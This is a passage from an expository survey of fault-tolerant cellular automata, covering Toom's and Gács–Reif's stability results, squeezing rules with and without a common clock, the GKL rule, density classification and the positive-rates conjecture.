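start       ...       ...       x..
            ...       ...       xx.
            ...       ...       xxx

step 1      ...       ...       ...
            ...       x..       x..
            ...       xx.       xx.

step 2      ...       ...       ...
            ...       ...       ...
            x..       ...       x..

step 3      ...       ...       ...
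            ...       ...       ...
            ...       ...       ...
```

At the first step the vote cuts the triangle in plane 5 from six wrong cells to three. Cells in plane 4 use the voted values of planes 4 and 5, so the same three positions become wrong there too. At the second step the vote leaves one wrong value in each of the two planes, and the one in plane 4 makes a cell in plane 3 wrong. The cell in plane 4 receives both wrong values, which cancel because flipping both bits doesn't change whether they differ. Each remaining wrong cell is alone in its plane, so the next vote removes it.

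The computing rule reads only along the line, so it can carry errors into new planes but never widens the affected area within a plane. The vote shrinks that area at every step. If the wrong cells in every plane lie within the triangle x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0, x + y ≤ s, none remain after s + 1 steps. By then the errors have reached at most s further planes on each side.

### Why the stability theorem carries over

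Toom's theorem covers monotone rules with two states, and the array's rule is usually not one of them. Even the comparison rule is not monotone, since changing a neighbour from 0 to 1 can change the result from 1 to 0. Miękisz and Taati (2025), in *Quasicrystalline Gibbs states in 4-dimensional lattice-gas models with finite-range interactions*, explain how to get round this limitation with a second automaton that tracks only errors.

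All the cells in a plane should hold the same state, so a vote among three of them gives the right state if at most one is wrong. A cell can therefore be wrong at the next step only if it faults, or if at least two voters are wrong in one of the planes it reads. The tracking automaton has the same grid as the array, and its cells hold 1 in exactly these cases and 0 otherwise. Every wrong cell in the array then has a 1 in the tracker. The tracker may also hold a 1 where the array is right, as it would for the cell in plane 4 where two errors cancelled.

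The tracker has two states. It is monotone because extra 1s never lead to fewer 1s later, and it is an eroder by the triangle argument above. The convex-hull criterion also shows that it is an eroder. If the same two of the three voters are 0 in every plane that a cell reads, the cell's next state is 0. Seen along the line, the hulls of these sets are the three sides of a triangle, which have no common point. Toom's theorem then implies that the all-0 state of the tracker is stable, so at low noise each cell of the array is probably right at any time.

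The tracker depends on which planes a cell reads, not on what f computes from them, so the same noise bound holds for every program. Gács calculated a safe noise rate of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹³ for this array.

The array can also preserve much more than one bit. If f leaves every state unchanged, the planes are independent memories, and an infinite row of planes can hold any sequence of symbols. Toom's examples had only finitely many stable periodic histories, and Gács and Reif think he probably did not notice that his theorem covered this case. Miękisz and Taati take an f with 17 states whose histories are tilings that never repeat. They use the array to build a model of matter in which a non-repeating pattern survives at low temperature.

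### The other proof: faults in sparse clusters

Planes in a real machine are finite, and Reif and Gács could not turn Toom's argument into an efficient result for finite planes. Instead, they proved stability by sorting faults according to how isolated they are, a method Gács had developed for automata on a line.

To make this exact, they divide space and time into four-dimensional blocks and group these into larger and larger blocks. A first-level block is noisy if it contains more than a set number of faults. A second-level block is noisy if more than four of its first-level blocks are noisy, a third-level block if more than eight of its second-level blocks are, and the limit keeps doubling at each level. Above the first level, a block is noisy only if several separate blocks inside it are noisy, so the probability of a noisy block is at most a power of the noise rate, with an exponent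 that grows from level to level. The side length of the blocks grows by a factor of at least 41,730 at each level, but the probabilities fall fast enough to make up for the growing number of places where trouble could start.

The main step is an induction over the levels. Away from noisy blocks of a given level, the remaining faults come in clusters that are small and far apart compared with the size of the block. A triangle of wrong cells loses some ground whenever it meets one of these clusters, but the vote has time to recover before the next one. At level k the loss is at most 0.2/k² of the full shrinking speed. Over all levels this adds up to

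0.2 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) ≈ 0.33,

so large triangles still shrink at about two thirds of the speed they would have without noise. If the loss had been the same at every level, the sum would have exceeded 1 and the argument would have failed.

A cell can then be wrong only if there is a noisy block in its recent past, and larger blocks can matter from further away. The probabilities of these blocks add up to a small total if the noise rate is below 10⁻²⁸. Gács and Reif call this bound "ridiculously small" and say they worked it out only because a referee insisted. Simulations by the physicist Charles Bennett suggest that the three-dimensional array tolerates somewhat less noise than Toom's rule on a plane, which tolerates a noise rate of about 0.05.

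### What reliability costs

Suppose the computation uses S cells and runs for T steps. The array then needs S planes, each an m by m grid with opposite edges joined. We still have to determine how large m must be.

A plane can fail when wrong cells form a chain long enough to reach around it, because no triangle encloses such a set. Such a chain takes a number of faults proportional to m, so its probability at a given place and time falls exponentially with m. It could form at about S × T × m² places and times, so m has to grow in proportion to log(ST). Each symbol then needs m² copies, which is on the order of log²(ST).

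Toom's proof directly gives a far worse result, with planes as wide as S + T. Gács and Reif reduced the width to log(ST) raised to a power slightly above 1, which approaches 1 as the computation gets larger. In a note added before printing, they report that Piotr Berman had adapted Toom's proof to planes with joined edges, which lowered the power to 1 and raised the safe noise rate to 10⁻⁷. The result appeared in Berman and Simon (1988), *Investigations of fault-tolerant networks of computers*.

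For a computation with 1,000 cells and a million steps, ST is 10⁹ and log₂(ST) is about 30. The theorem gives m as a constant times log(ST) but does not specify the constant. If the constant were 1, m would be about 30.

| Computation | m | Copies of each symbol | Cells in the array |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 cells, 10⁶ steps | 30 | 900 | 900,000 |
| 1,000 cells, 10⁹ steps | 40 | 1,600 | 1,600,000 |
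| 1,000 cells, 10⁶ steps, constant of 10 | 300 | 90,000 | 90,000,000 |

A computation that runs a thousand times longer needs less than twice as many cells. The constant affects the number of cells much more than the length of the computation does, and it must be larger when the noise rate is close to the limit. With planes of width S + T, the first computation would need about 10¹² copies of each symbol.

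Gács and Reif conjecture that, for actual computation, the extra space multiplied by the extra time must be at least logarithmic in the size of the computation. A constant factor is enough for storage alone. Their array is above the conjectured minimum for computation because it uses a log² factor of extra space, though it uses no extra time.

### What the construction takes for granted

The array protects the cells' states but not the rule they follow, and it withstands only temporary faults. If cells could break permanently at a constant rate, almost all of them would soon be broken. Gács and Reif expected their block method to work for a fixed set of manufacturing defects, but they did not prove it. A universal automaton reads its program from the cells, so the votes protect the program as well as the data. They cannot correct a mistake in the program, because every copy contains it.

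The array also needs its input already copied, with each symbol written across its whole plane. This encoding is simple, and so is reading the result, since any cell of a plane probably holds the right symbol. But the copying takes place outside the array, so if a plane starts out filled with the wrong symbol, the array will compute with that symbol. The size of the planes depends on how long the computation will run, so whoever builds the array must know this roughly in advance.

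The third dimension makes heat hard to remove. Every cell produces heat at a steady rate, because correcting errors erases information. Gács concludes that nobody could build such an array to arbitrary size, because each cell would need its own escape route for the heat. In the example above, the array is a bar 1,000 cells long and 30 by 30 across, so heat does not have far to travel, but the distance grows with m. The joined edges are easier to deal with, because folding each plane in both directions brings opposite edges together with short links. The cells at the folds then need a slightly different rule.

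Finally, all the cells have to update at the same tick. If cells never faulted, there would be a simple way to do without a common clock. Each cell would store its previous state, its current state and its step count modulo 3. By comparing counts, a cell could tell whether a neighbour was a step ahead or a step behind. It would wait for neighbours that were behind and use the previous state of those that were ahead. With faults, the count can be wrong, and Gács and Reif knew of no equally simple method for turning a reliable array with a common clock into a reliable one without it. Bennett's simulations of the three-dimensional array with counters of this kind looked promising to them, but they had no proof.

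## Squeezing rules: two-dimensional memories with and without a common clock

The proofs for Toom's rule and the Gács–Reif array both assume that all cells update at the same tick. Without a common clock, some of the squeezing codes that Lake and Ro introduced in September 2025 keep a bit, while others lose it almost at once. Squeezing codes also remove islands in a new way. The main one, the R rule, treats opposite directions alike but not 0 and 1, whereas Toom's rule treats 0 and 1 alike but favours one direction.

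The R rule alternates between two operations on a square grid:

- In an OR step, a cell becomes 1 if it or its western or eastern neighbour is 1, and otherwise 0.
- In an AND step, a cell becomes 1 if it and its northern and southern neighbours are all 1, and otherwise 0.

An OR step makes an island of 1s one cell wider on each side, and an AND step removes its top and bottom rows. A 3 by 3 island lasts four steps:

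```
start     OR        AND       OR        AND
.......   .......   .......   .......   .......
..111..   .11111.   .......   .......   .......
..111..   .11111.   .11111.   1111111   .......
..111..   .11111.   .......   .......   .......
```

The number of wrong cells goes from 9 to 15, 5, 7 and then 0. A square of side n loses two rows with every pair of steps, so it disappears after about n steps. Some islands grow much larger first. A column of 100 wrong cells becomes a block of 2,550 after 25 pairs of steps and vanishes after 50. Islands of 0s behave the same way rotated 90 degrees, growing taller and thinner.

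With a common clock, the R rule is stable by Toom's theorem. We can treat an OR step and the following AND step as a single update. This update sets a cell to 0 if three horizontally adjacent cells, centred on the cell itself or on the cell just above or below it, were all 0. The convex hulls of these three null sets are parallel segments with no common point, so the rule is an eroder for islands of 1s. Swapping 0 and 1 and turning the grid by 90 degrees gives the same result for islands of 0s.

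The R rule withstands biased noise because its horizontal edges move into regions of 1s and its vertical edges move into regions of 0s. In Lake and Ro's equations for large islands, bias adds the same speed to edges facing every direction. If that speed is lower than the squeezing speed, islands of 0s and islands of 1s both still collapse.

Unlike Toom's rule, the R rule recovers from any starting pattern on a finite grid, at least when cells update at random times and no faults occur. OR updates can fill every row that contains a 1 with 1s. If some row is all 0, AND updates can then spread its 0s over the whole grid. With random updating, such a sequence must eventually occur. In Lake and Ro's simulations on a grid of side 200, cells starting from random patterns quickly came to agree. The R rule is therefore both a noise-resistant memory and, if agreement is the legitimate state, self-stabilizing.

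### Which local votes work, and a search for other rules

A month before the squeezing codes appeared, Pajouheshgar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) showed in *Exploring the Landscape of Non-Equilibrium Memories with Neural Cellular Automata* which local majority votes preserve a bit against noise of any bias. The voters for each cell can be any set of cells in the 3 by 3 block around it. With a common clock, such a vote is a robust memory if and only if no 180-degree rotation about a cell leaves the set of voters unchanged.

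Symmetry causes failure here for the same reason as in the five-cell vote, where the convex hulls of all the majorities share the centre. Replacing the cell's own vote with that of its north-eastern neighbour repairs the five-cell vote. The triangle of northern, north-eastern and eastern voters then meets the triangle of northern, western and southern voters only at the northern voter. That voter lies outside the triangle of western, southern and eastern voters, so the three triangles have no common point.

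The theorem requires the voters to be close together. For example, a vote among a cell, its western neighbour and the cell two places to its east is not symmetric, but it leaves any run of three or more 1s frozen.

Voting rules are a small fraction of the possible rules. A two-state rule on a 3 by 3 block specifies a result for each of 512 input patterns, so there are 2⁵¹² such rules, and almost none of them are memories. Pajouheshgar and colleagues searched for memories with neural cellular automata, in which the cells hold real numbers and a small neural network serves as the rule. They started each network with random weights and trained it by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce a measure of failure. Here the measure was how badly the rule erased large islands in the presence of noise. Large islands are rare in ordinary noisy runs, so the researchers added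 them to the training patterns. At the end of training they converted each network into a two-state rule.

Judging by simulation, 37 of 1,000 training runs produced robust memories. None of the 37 rules was a majority vote or treated 0 and 1 alike. All but six of the 1,000 rules were monotone, and those six were all memories. Most of the failed rules behaved much like symmetric votes. One of the successful rules squeezes islands at an oblique angle, and another shrinks them into small triangles. Many rules close to these two and to the repaired five-cell vote also shrink both kinds of island. It took at least 50 random changes to a rule's table of 512 results before half of the altered rules lost that ability.

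One of the non-monotone rules stores its bit reliably only when there is noise. Without noise, small islands of 0s in a background of 1s stay frozen, so the rule is not an eroder. Moderate noise with a slight bias towards 1 breaks these islands up, and the rule can then store either value. So a rule doesn't have to be an eroder to work as a memory, at least if it is non-monotone.

Much of the recent interest in such rules comes from quantum computing, where researchers want local rules that can decode a quantum memory, that is, find and undo its errors. Pajouheshgar and colleagues point out that this task is easier in one respect, because one can reasonably assume that the classical hardware running the decoder makes no errors.

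### What changes without a clock

In the usual model without a clock, each cell updates at its own random times, on average once per unit of time. During one unit, about 37% of cells do not update at all and about 26% update more than once. Under the R rule, each update is an OR or an AND with equal probability, so some cells widen an island while others thin it.

The squeezing code that Lake and Ro call T fails under these conditions. Its OR and AND steps both use the cell, its eastern neighbour and its southern neighbour. With a common clock, it is an eroder and a robust memory. Without one, a cell whose eastern and southern neighbours differ flips back and forth at random, because an OR update sets it to 1 and an AND update sets it to 0, whatever it held before. The cells to its west and north read this random state, so their own neighbours are likely to differ too. In simulations, the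 edge of an island breaks up into a disordered region that spreads across the grid, even without faults.

Lake and Ro also studied intermediate cases, in which a common clock ticks but each cell skips some ticks at random. Without noise, the T rule still removes islands if cells update on more than about 38.5% of ticks. Although the rule fails without a common clock, they proved that it withstands a little noise if cells rarely skip a tick.

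A common clock can also make a memory less reliable. Pajouheshgar and colleagues altered their rules so that a cell becomes 1 when its whole 3 by 3 block is 0. With a common clock, a grid that stores 0 then turns almost entirely to 1 in a single step. Without one, the altered rules produce scattered wrong cells, which updates of nearby cells usually correct before they accumulate.

### Gray's theorem for Toom's rule

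Toom's rule does not need a common clock, as Lawrence Gray proved in *Toom's Stability Theorem in Continuous Time* (1999). Chakraborty and Lee explain in *Renormalization for Robust Memory without Synchronization* (2026) that Gray's theorem covers rules under which the same surroundings never allow a cell to change both from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0. Toom's rule has this property because a cell can only change to the state its northern and eastern neighbours share, and keeps its own state if they differ. An unlucky order of updates can delay a correction, but without new faults it cannot undo a correction behind an advancing diagonal edge.

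Suppose that every cell north-east of a diagonal line is right and every other cell is wrong. A cell just behind the line becomes right at its next update. A cell further back becomes right, at the latest, at its first update after both its northern and eastern neighbours have done so. For a cell q diagonals behind the line, the delay is therefore the longest total waiting time along any of at most 2^q chains of cells. Chakraborty and Lee bound the probability that this takes longer than t by

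4^q × e^(−t/2).

For q = 100 and t = 500, the bound is below 10⁻⁴⁸. The edge therefore keeps advancing at a steady speed and is very unlikely to fall far behind. Over a long enough period, the rule without a clock does at least what a suitable eroder with a clock would do, except in rare cases. Gray's proof relies on this comparison.

### Grouping cells and time into blocks

The R rule falls outside Gray's theorem because a cell with a 1 to its west and a 0 to its north can change either way. Chakraborty and Lee prove a criterion for monotone rules that allows this. The argument for a grid that should hold 0 goes as follows.

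1. Find the directions in which a straight edge is a barrier, meaning that errors on one side can never enter a clean region on the other, whatever the order of updates. There must be enough barriers to confine an island between them, and at least one must advance into the island.
2. Divide the grid into equal blocks and time into equal periods. Count a block as wrong if it contains even one wrong cell.
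3. Define a rule for blocks with a common clock. A block becomes clean if, for at least one barrier direction, all the blocks in a fixed region on the clean side of it were clean. The barriers make this rule an eroder.
4. Show that the actual cells nearly always do at least as well as the block rule. The test case is the worst possible one, in which every cell outside the clean region starts wrong and every cell beyond a surrounding buffer stays wrong throughout. The probability that the target block still contains an error at the end of the period must go to zero as the blocks get larger.
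5. Treat each failure of this test, and each fault inside a buffer, as a fault of the block rule. If ε is the noise rate, a block faults with probability at most r + εbT, where r is the failure probability without noise, b the number of cells in the buffer and T the length of the period.

Neighbouring buffers overlap, so block faults are not independent. But a buffer spans only a fixed number of blocks, whatever the block size, so in any set of block faults at least a fixed fraction have buffers that do not overlap. These faults are independent, so the probability of the whole set falls exponentially with its size, which is the condition Toom's theorem requires. The theorem then shows that each block, and so each cell, is probably right at any time. Larger blocks reduce r but increase bT, so the proof fixes the block size first and then makes ε small enough. The criterion therefore shows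 that some safe noise rate exists but does not give its value.

### The R rule and the cross-gated rule

For the R rule with a stored 0, the barriers are horizontal. A row of 0s stays that way because OR updates read only cells in the same row and AND updates never turn a 0 into a 1. In the row just below, each AND update resets a cell to 0, while an OR update can spread a 1 to the next cell along the row. AND updates therefore act like recoveries, and OR updates like infections, in the contact process, the standard model of an epidemic on a line. The contact process dies out if the infection rate per infected neighbour is below about 1.649 times the recovery rate. The 1s spread no faster than infections do in that model, so if OR updates are less than about 1.649 times as frequent as AND updates, the row soon clears, and the row below it can then clear in the same way.

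A clean strip of finite width also shrinks as errors enter from its ends. Chakraborty and Lee therefore use blocks H rows high and about H log H cells wide, which leaves enough margin for the strip to narrow with every row it clears. A block 1,000 rows high is about 7,000 cells wide.

Storing a 1 requires the opposite limit, so the proof covers the R rule whenever the ratio of OR to AND updates is between about 0.61 and 1.65. Lake and Ro had only simulated the case of equal rates. The rule itself seems to fail when the rates are too unequal. In Chakraborty and Lee's simulations, a 60 by 60 island of 1s vanishes when AND updates are three quarters as frequent as OR updates, but spreads sideways without stopping when they are half as frequent.

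Chakraborty and Lee also designed a cross-gated rule that has no such limit. It has two kinds of update, each of which uses both OR and AND:

- Under update A, a cell becomes 1 if its eastern neighbour is 1 or its northern and southern neighbours both are, and otherwise 0.
- Under update B, a cell becomes 1 if its northern neighbour is 1 and at least one of its eastern and western neighbours is, and otherwise 0.

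In a row below a clean row, A copies the state of the eastern neighbour, which moves errors along the row without raising their average number, and B sets the cell to 0. The share of wrong cells in such a row therefore falls exponentially as long as B happens at all, however rarely. The rule provably preserves a stored 0 or 1 under weak noise of any bias and for any ratio of the two update rates. When A is 100 times as frequent as B, a 60 by 60 island of 1s spreads widely as it drifts west before disappearing.

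### Three dimensions

The three-dimensional R rule applies OR along two axes and AND along the third. It is a robust memory with a common clock but fails without one. In three dimensions, the exposed part of an island is a flat face instead of a row, so an error can spread in four directions. If all three kinds of update are equally frequent, errors on the face spread at a rate of at least 1/2 per wrong neighbour, and each error is corrected at a rate of at most 1. The critical infection rate for the contact process on a plane is about 0.41, so the errors have a positive chance of persisting forever, even if they start from a finite island and no faults occur. This step is not fully rigorous because 0.41 is a numerical estimate.

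Chakraborty and Lee avoid the problem with a three-dimensional cross-gated rule. A 0 becomes 1 if it has a neighbouring 1 along each of the first and second axes, and a 1 becomes 0 if it has a neighbouring 0 along each of the second and third axes. In the layers that matter for the proof, errors can spread only along lines, so the one-dimensional limit applies again. The proof covers ratios of the two update rates between about 0.61 and 1.65.

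Higher dimensions also weaken squeezing for another reason. In a variant of the R rule, each update ignores the cell's own state and takes the OR or the AND of two neighbours. If each neighbour were independently 1 with probability q, OR would give 1 with probability 2q − q² and AND with probability q². These average to q, so on average the rule would correct nothing. It works only because neighbouring errors tend to occur together, and this correlation weakens as the number of dimensions grows. Taking short-range correlations into account, Lake and Ro estimated that without a clock this variant has a threshold of 1/(1 + 4d²) in an even number of dimensions d. That is 5.9% on a plane, where simulations give 3.8%, and 1.5% in four dimensions.

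### How long the memories last

Lake and Ro measured memory time as the average time until the cells' net majority for the stored value falls to half of its initial size. Below a critical noise probability p_c, their simulations without a clock fit

memory time = f(p) × (p_c/p)^(αL),

where p is the probability that noise overwrites an updating cell, L is the side of the grid, and f is a polynomial. For the R rule under balanced noise, α is about 1/3. At half the critical noise, enlarging the grid from side 30 to side 60 would therefore multiply the memory time by about 1,000. For their weakest squeezing code that works without a clock, α is only about 1/20, and the same enlargement would multiply the memory time by less than 3.

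The table gives critical values of p in percent. Under the worst bias, noise sets every overwritten cell to the wrong state.

| Rule | Clock, balanced noise | Clock, worst bias | No clock, balanced noise | No clock, worst bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired five-cell vote | 32 | 5 | 26 | 4 |
| Learned rule, shrinks islands to triangles | 32 | 5 | 22 | 3 |
| Learned rule, squeezes obliquely | 34 | 9 | 26 | 8 |
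| R rule | 15 | not reported | 2.5–3 | about half as much |

Without a common clock, the R rule loses about four fifths of its noise tolerance, while the other three rules lose much less. Of the four, the R rule has the strongest proof but tolerates the least noise. Under balanced noise, Toom's rule has a critical value of about 14%.

The R rule has an advantage on a grid with open edges, which is more realistic than the joined opposite edges used in most simulations. With open edges, the north-eastern corner cell under Toom's rule has no neighbours to correct it. If all noise pushes towards 1, the corner stays at 1 once it has changed, and the cells to its west and south then also stay at 1 once noise has changed them. The errors spread from the corner and cover most of the grid in a time only proportional to L. Under the R rule, cells on the boundary behave much like those in the interior,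 and noise still has to change at least L cells to reverse the stored bit, so the rule's memory time grows exponentially with L.

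## Simple rules on a line and the positive-rates conjecture

All the rules described so far that keep a bit under noise of any bias run on grids of at least two dimensions. On a line, an island has only two ends, and nobody has proved that a simple rule can keep a bit there under every kind of noise. For years, researchers conjectured that no rule on a line, however complicated, could keep one.

### Why majority voting fails on a line

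Three-cell majority never changes an island of two or more cells, so only faults can alter its length. Suppose an island of 1s has 0s to its right. A single fault can move its right-hand end in four ways:

- If the last 1 becomes 0, it stays 0, and the island is one cell shorter.
- If the 1 before it becomes 0, the last 1 has 0s on both sides. At the next step the faulty cell recovers and the last 1 becomes 0, so the island is again one cell shorter.
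- If the first 0 outside becomes 1, it stays 1, and the island is one cell longer.
- If the next 0 out becomes 1, the 0 in between has 1s on both sides. It joins the island at the next step, while the faulty cell returns to 0.

When faults in both directions are equally common, each end wanders at random, and so does the length of the island. If every cell faults independently with probability 0.01, an island's length changes about once in 12 steps, and an island of ten cells has a better than even chance of lasting 2,000 steps. Gács points out that every island would eventually close, but that the average time to close is infinite because some islands first grow very long.

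Meanwhile, faults create new islands. A given pair of neighbours faults together with probability 0.0001 at each step, so a stretch of 100 cells gains a new pair of wrong cells about once in 100 steps. Most pairs soon disappear, but roughly one in n grows to n cells before it does. Whichever state the line started from, it eventually consists of long stretches of 0s and 1s with wandering boundaries. If the noise favours 1, the ends of islands of 1s drift outwards and the 1s take over.

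### The Stavskaya model

In the early 1960s, a group around Ilya Piatetski-Shapiro in Moscow began studying noisy automata. One of their first questions was whether any non-trivial example could remember its starting state. O. N. Stavskaya found a candidate through computer experiments, which she and Piatetski-Shapiro published in 1968.

The cells form a line, and each is either healthy (0) or sick (1). At each step, a cell stays healthy if both it and its right-hand neighbour were healthy. Otherwise, it is healthy with probability ε and sick with probability 1 − ε.

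Suppose that all cells start sick. A cell is then sick at a later time exactly when an unbroken chain of infection leads back from it to the start. Each link goes back one step in time, to the same cell or its right-hand neighbour, and no cell on the chain recovers at the moment the chain passes through it. A cell is healthy only if recoveries have cut every such chain, which is unlikely when ε is small, however much time has passed. M. A. Shnirman and Toom each proved this in 1968, making the model one of the first noisy automata proved to have a memory. Above a critical value of ε, the infection dies out from any starting state. According to Ponselet, Toom proved that this value lies between 0.09 and 0.323, and simulations put it at about 0.2945.

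Below the critical value, a line that starts healthy stays healthy and a line that starts sick stays mostly sick. But the healthy line stays healthy only because a healthy cell with a healthy neighbour cannot become sick in this model. Without recoveries, the rule erases every island of healthy cells, while an island of sick cells spreads left forever.

Suppose instead that such a cell falls sick spontaneously with probability one in a million per step. The infection spreads left at nearly one cell per step. A given cell can catch an infection that began n steps ago in any of the n nearest cells to its right, so over 1,500 steps there are more than a million chances for an infection to reach it. The healthy line soon becomes mostly sick. Ponselet cites Lawrence Gray for the general result that if all the fault probabilities are very small but nonzero, every starting state leads to the same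 mostly sick state.

### The conjecture and the reasons for it

Toom's examples of 1974 refuted the general conjecture about positive rates only for grids of two or more dimensions. The positive-rates conjecture, as researchers now use the name, says that **every automaton on a line with positive rates, finitely many states and a finite neighbourhood is ergodic.**

There were good reasons to believe it. One was the weakness of monotone rules. Ponselet gives a short proof that no monotone two-state rule on a line removes both islands of 0s and islands of 1s:

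1. Suppose that the rule removes islands of 1s. By Toom's criterion, the hulls of its null sets have no common point. On a line, this means that two of them are separate intervals, with a gap between them.
2. Any set of cells that can force the result 1 must share a cell with each of these two null sets. Otherwise the rule would have to give both 0 and 1 when one set was all 0 and the other all 1.
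3. The hull of every set that can force a 1 therefore covers the gap. These hulls have points in common, so the rule does not remove islands of 0s.

This proof doesn't settle what happens under noise, because a system might keep some trace of its starting state without holding both uniform states stable. Gray ruled this out for monotone two-state systems on a line with positive rates, where each cell reads only itself and its two nearest neighbours. He proved that every such system is ergodic, in 1982 for cells without a common clock and in 1987 for cells with one. Both theorems cover majority voting, for which the argument about wandering ends had been informal.

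The one-dimensional Ising model gave another reason to believe the conjecture. Reversing a block in a row of aligned magnets takes the same energy whatever the block's length, because only the magnets at its two ends then point the opposite way from a neighbour outside it. At any temperature above zero, heat therefore breaks the line into blocks, and the model has a single equilibrium. Automata that correspond to such equilibrium models are also ergodic.

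None of this applies to rules that are neither monotone nor equivalent to an equilibrium model. Gács used such a rule to refute the conjecture in 1986. Głuchowski and Menz (2025) report in *Ergodicity Criterion for One-Sided, One-Dimensional IPS with a Long-Lived State* that his rule has 2²⁹³ states per cell, and they still expect the conjecture to hold for sufficiently simple systems.

### The Gács–Kurdyumov–Levin rule

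In 1978, eight years before that refutation, Gács, Kurdyumov and Leonid Levin had found a two-state rule on a line that removes islands of both kinds. Researchers call it the GKL rule, and Bušić, Fatès and colleagues (2018), in *Density classification on infinite lattices and trees*, state it as follows:

- A cell at 0 takes the majority of itself and the cells one and three places to its left.
- A cell at 1 takes the majority of itself and the cells one and three places to its right.

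So a 0 changes only if both of the cells it reads on the left are 1, and a 1 changes only if both of the cells it reads on the right are 0. This is what happens to an island of five 1s, with dots for 0s:

```
start   .11111.......
1       .1111.1......
2       .111.1.1.....
3       .11.1.1.1....
4       .1...1.1.1...
5       ........1.1..
6       ...........1.
7       .............
```

The left end of the island is stable, because the 1s there have a 1 to their right and the 0s outside have only 0s to their left. The right end breaks up into a zone of alternating 0s and 1s, which expands by one cell per step in both directions. Once the zone covers the whole island, 0s replace it from the left at three cells per step. The right edge of the zone still moves at one cell per step, so the 0s catch up and erase the zone. A solid block of n cells, for n of at least 3, disappears after 2n − 3 steps.

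The rule stays the same if we swap 0 with 1 and left with right, so an island of 0s vanishes in the mirror image of this process.

The rule can remove both kinds of island because it is not monotone. A 0 with 1s one and three places to its left and 0s to its right becomes 1 at the next step. If the cell were 1 instead, the rule would use the cells to its right, and the cell would become 0. Under a monotone rule, changing a cell from 0 to 1 can never change the result from 1 to 0.

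A full proof that the rule erases every finite island came about a decade later, according to *Homogeneous States of Finite Periodic CA with GKL Rules*. The same paper proves a version for a ring of cells, in which all cells eventually take the state of a single uniform block if that block fills more than half of the ring at the start.

### What noise does to the GKL rule

Park showed in a 1996 thesis that the GKL rule eventually loses all information about its starting state when the noise is biased. Gács says the result covers strongly biased noise, while Ponselet states it for any bias.

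The alternating zone makes the rule vulnerable. If a fault turns a 0 in the zone into a 1, it produces three 1s in a row. This run grows by two cells per step, because its left end moves left by three cells per step and its right end moves left by only one. The run soon joins the solid part of the island. A fault that turns a 1 into a 0 likewise produces a run of 0s that grows to the right and helps to erase the island.

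A small island disappears before faults in the zone matter. For a long island, the zone soon becomes so wide that faults are bound to hit it. If the noise rate is 0.01 and every fault produces a 1, the first fault hits the zone after about a dozen steps on average. The 1s then keep refilling the zone from the left while the zone's right edge continues to advance into the 0s, so a long island can grow instead of shrinking.

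If faults in both directions are equally common, neither kind of run has an advantage, and nobody has proved whether the rule retains information about its initial state. Ponselet mentions simulations that suggest it doesn't.

A variant with four states offers slightly more hope. *Density classification performance and ergodicity of the Gacs-Kurdyumov-Levin cellular automaton model IV* (2017) reports simulations on a ring of 400 cells in which the variant appears to keep its bit below a noise rate of about 0.016. Losing the bit at that rate would require an island large enough to survive and grow, which the paper describes as exceedingly unlikely to form by chance. But this argument applies only to small systems, since such islands do form on an infinite line and eventually reach any given cell.

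### Deciding which state has the majority

The GKL rule is also a well-known candidate for a related task called density classification. The cells start in an arbitrary pattern, no faults occur afterwards, and all cells must end up in whichever state was more common at the start. Unlike a noisy memory, which must keep correcting a small share of errors, a classifier must correct a single batch that may include almost half of the cells.

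Mark Land and Richard Belew proved in 1995 that no deterministic rule can classify perfectly on finite rings of every size, and Bušić and colleagues extended this to rules with random choices. Their argument is that a perfect classifier could never change the number of 1s. Suppose it could turn a ring of five cells with three 1s into one with four. A ring made of 100 copies of the first pattern followed by 101 0s has one more 0 than it has 1s. After one step, almost every copy has gained a 1, so 1s are in the majority and the rule would wrongly have to turn the whole ring to 1. But a rule that never changes the number of 1s cannot take a mixed ring to a uniform state, so no perfect classifier exists.

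Some rules come close. In the traffic rule, each 1 moves one place to the right if the cell there is 0, like a car on a single-lane road, so the number of 1s never changes. Nazim Fatès combined this rule with voting. At every step, each cell takes the three-cell majority with a small probability α and otherwise follows the traffic rule. For a ring of any given size, the probability of a wrong answer can be made as small as one likes by choosing α small enough.

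The task is different on an infinite grid, where each cell starts at 1 with probability p, independently of the others. Every cell must settle at 1 if p is above ½ and at 0 if p is below ½. Bušić and colleagues proved that Toom's rule does this on a two-dimensional grid. If p is above ½, all the islands of 0s are finite, and large ones are so rare that only finitely many islands can affect a given cell. The rule erases each island without joining any two, so every cell eventually stays at 1.

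On a line, finite islands don't help in the same way, because for any p strictly between 0 and 1 all islands of both states are finite. No one has proved that any two-state rule solves the problem there. Bušić and colleagues conjecture that the GKL rule does, as does Fatès's mixture when α is small enough. The GKL rule is probably harder to analyse because it has many frozen patterns. Any sequence made up of the blocks 001 and 011 never changes, and its share of 1s can be anywhere between one third and two thirds.

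Bušić and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of classifying density on the line may be connected with the positive-rates conjecture. However, the GKL rule shows that a good classifier need not preserve information under noise. It may turn out to classify every density correctly without noise, but biased noise makes it forget its initial configuration, even a uniform one.

The problem becomes easy if each cell can store a second bit. The first bit follows the traffic rule, and the second records the value of the last matching pair, 00 or 11, that the cell formed with its left-hand neighbour. If 1s were in the majority at the start, then after some time only pairs of 1s pass any given cell, and its second bit stays at 1. The second bits then give the right answer in every cell, although the first bits never become uniform.

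### Later results on simple rules

No one has yet proved that a simple rule on a line can remember its initial state under positive-rate noise. Marsan, Sablik and Törmä (2025), in *A perturbed cellular automaton with two phase transitions for the ergodicity*, observe that most automata seem to forget their initial state under such noise. This has been proved only for particular classes.

The simplest open case, according to *Time-Scaling, Ergodicity and Covariance Decay of Interacting Particle Systems* (2023), is a line of two-state cells without a common clock, in which each cell reads only its own state and that of its right-hand neighbour. Four numbers define such a system, the probabilities that an updating cell becomes 1 given each combination of the two states. Głuchowski and Menz cover most of the remaining choices of these numbers with a simple test. Suppose that at every update,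 whatever its surroundings, a cell enters some state with probability at least β and leaves it with probability at most δ. If δ is less than √2 × β, the system forgets its initial state.

In one example, cells leave 0 with probability 0.02 and enter it with probability at least 0.1, so the condition holds easily. The 0s then form long-lasting walls. If two copies of the line start differently but use the same random choices, both have 0s at the walls, and the differences between them cannot cross. This method doesn't extend to a plane, where differences can go around a wall.

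Among systems of this kind, the question remains open only for noisy versions of the East model, in which a cell can change only while its right-hand neighbour is 1. Głuchowski and Menz expect any added noise to make these forget their initial state too. The standard tools for the East model don't apply, because they require a reversible process and almost any noise destroys reversibility.

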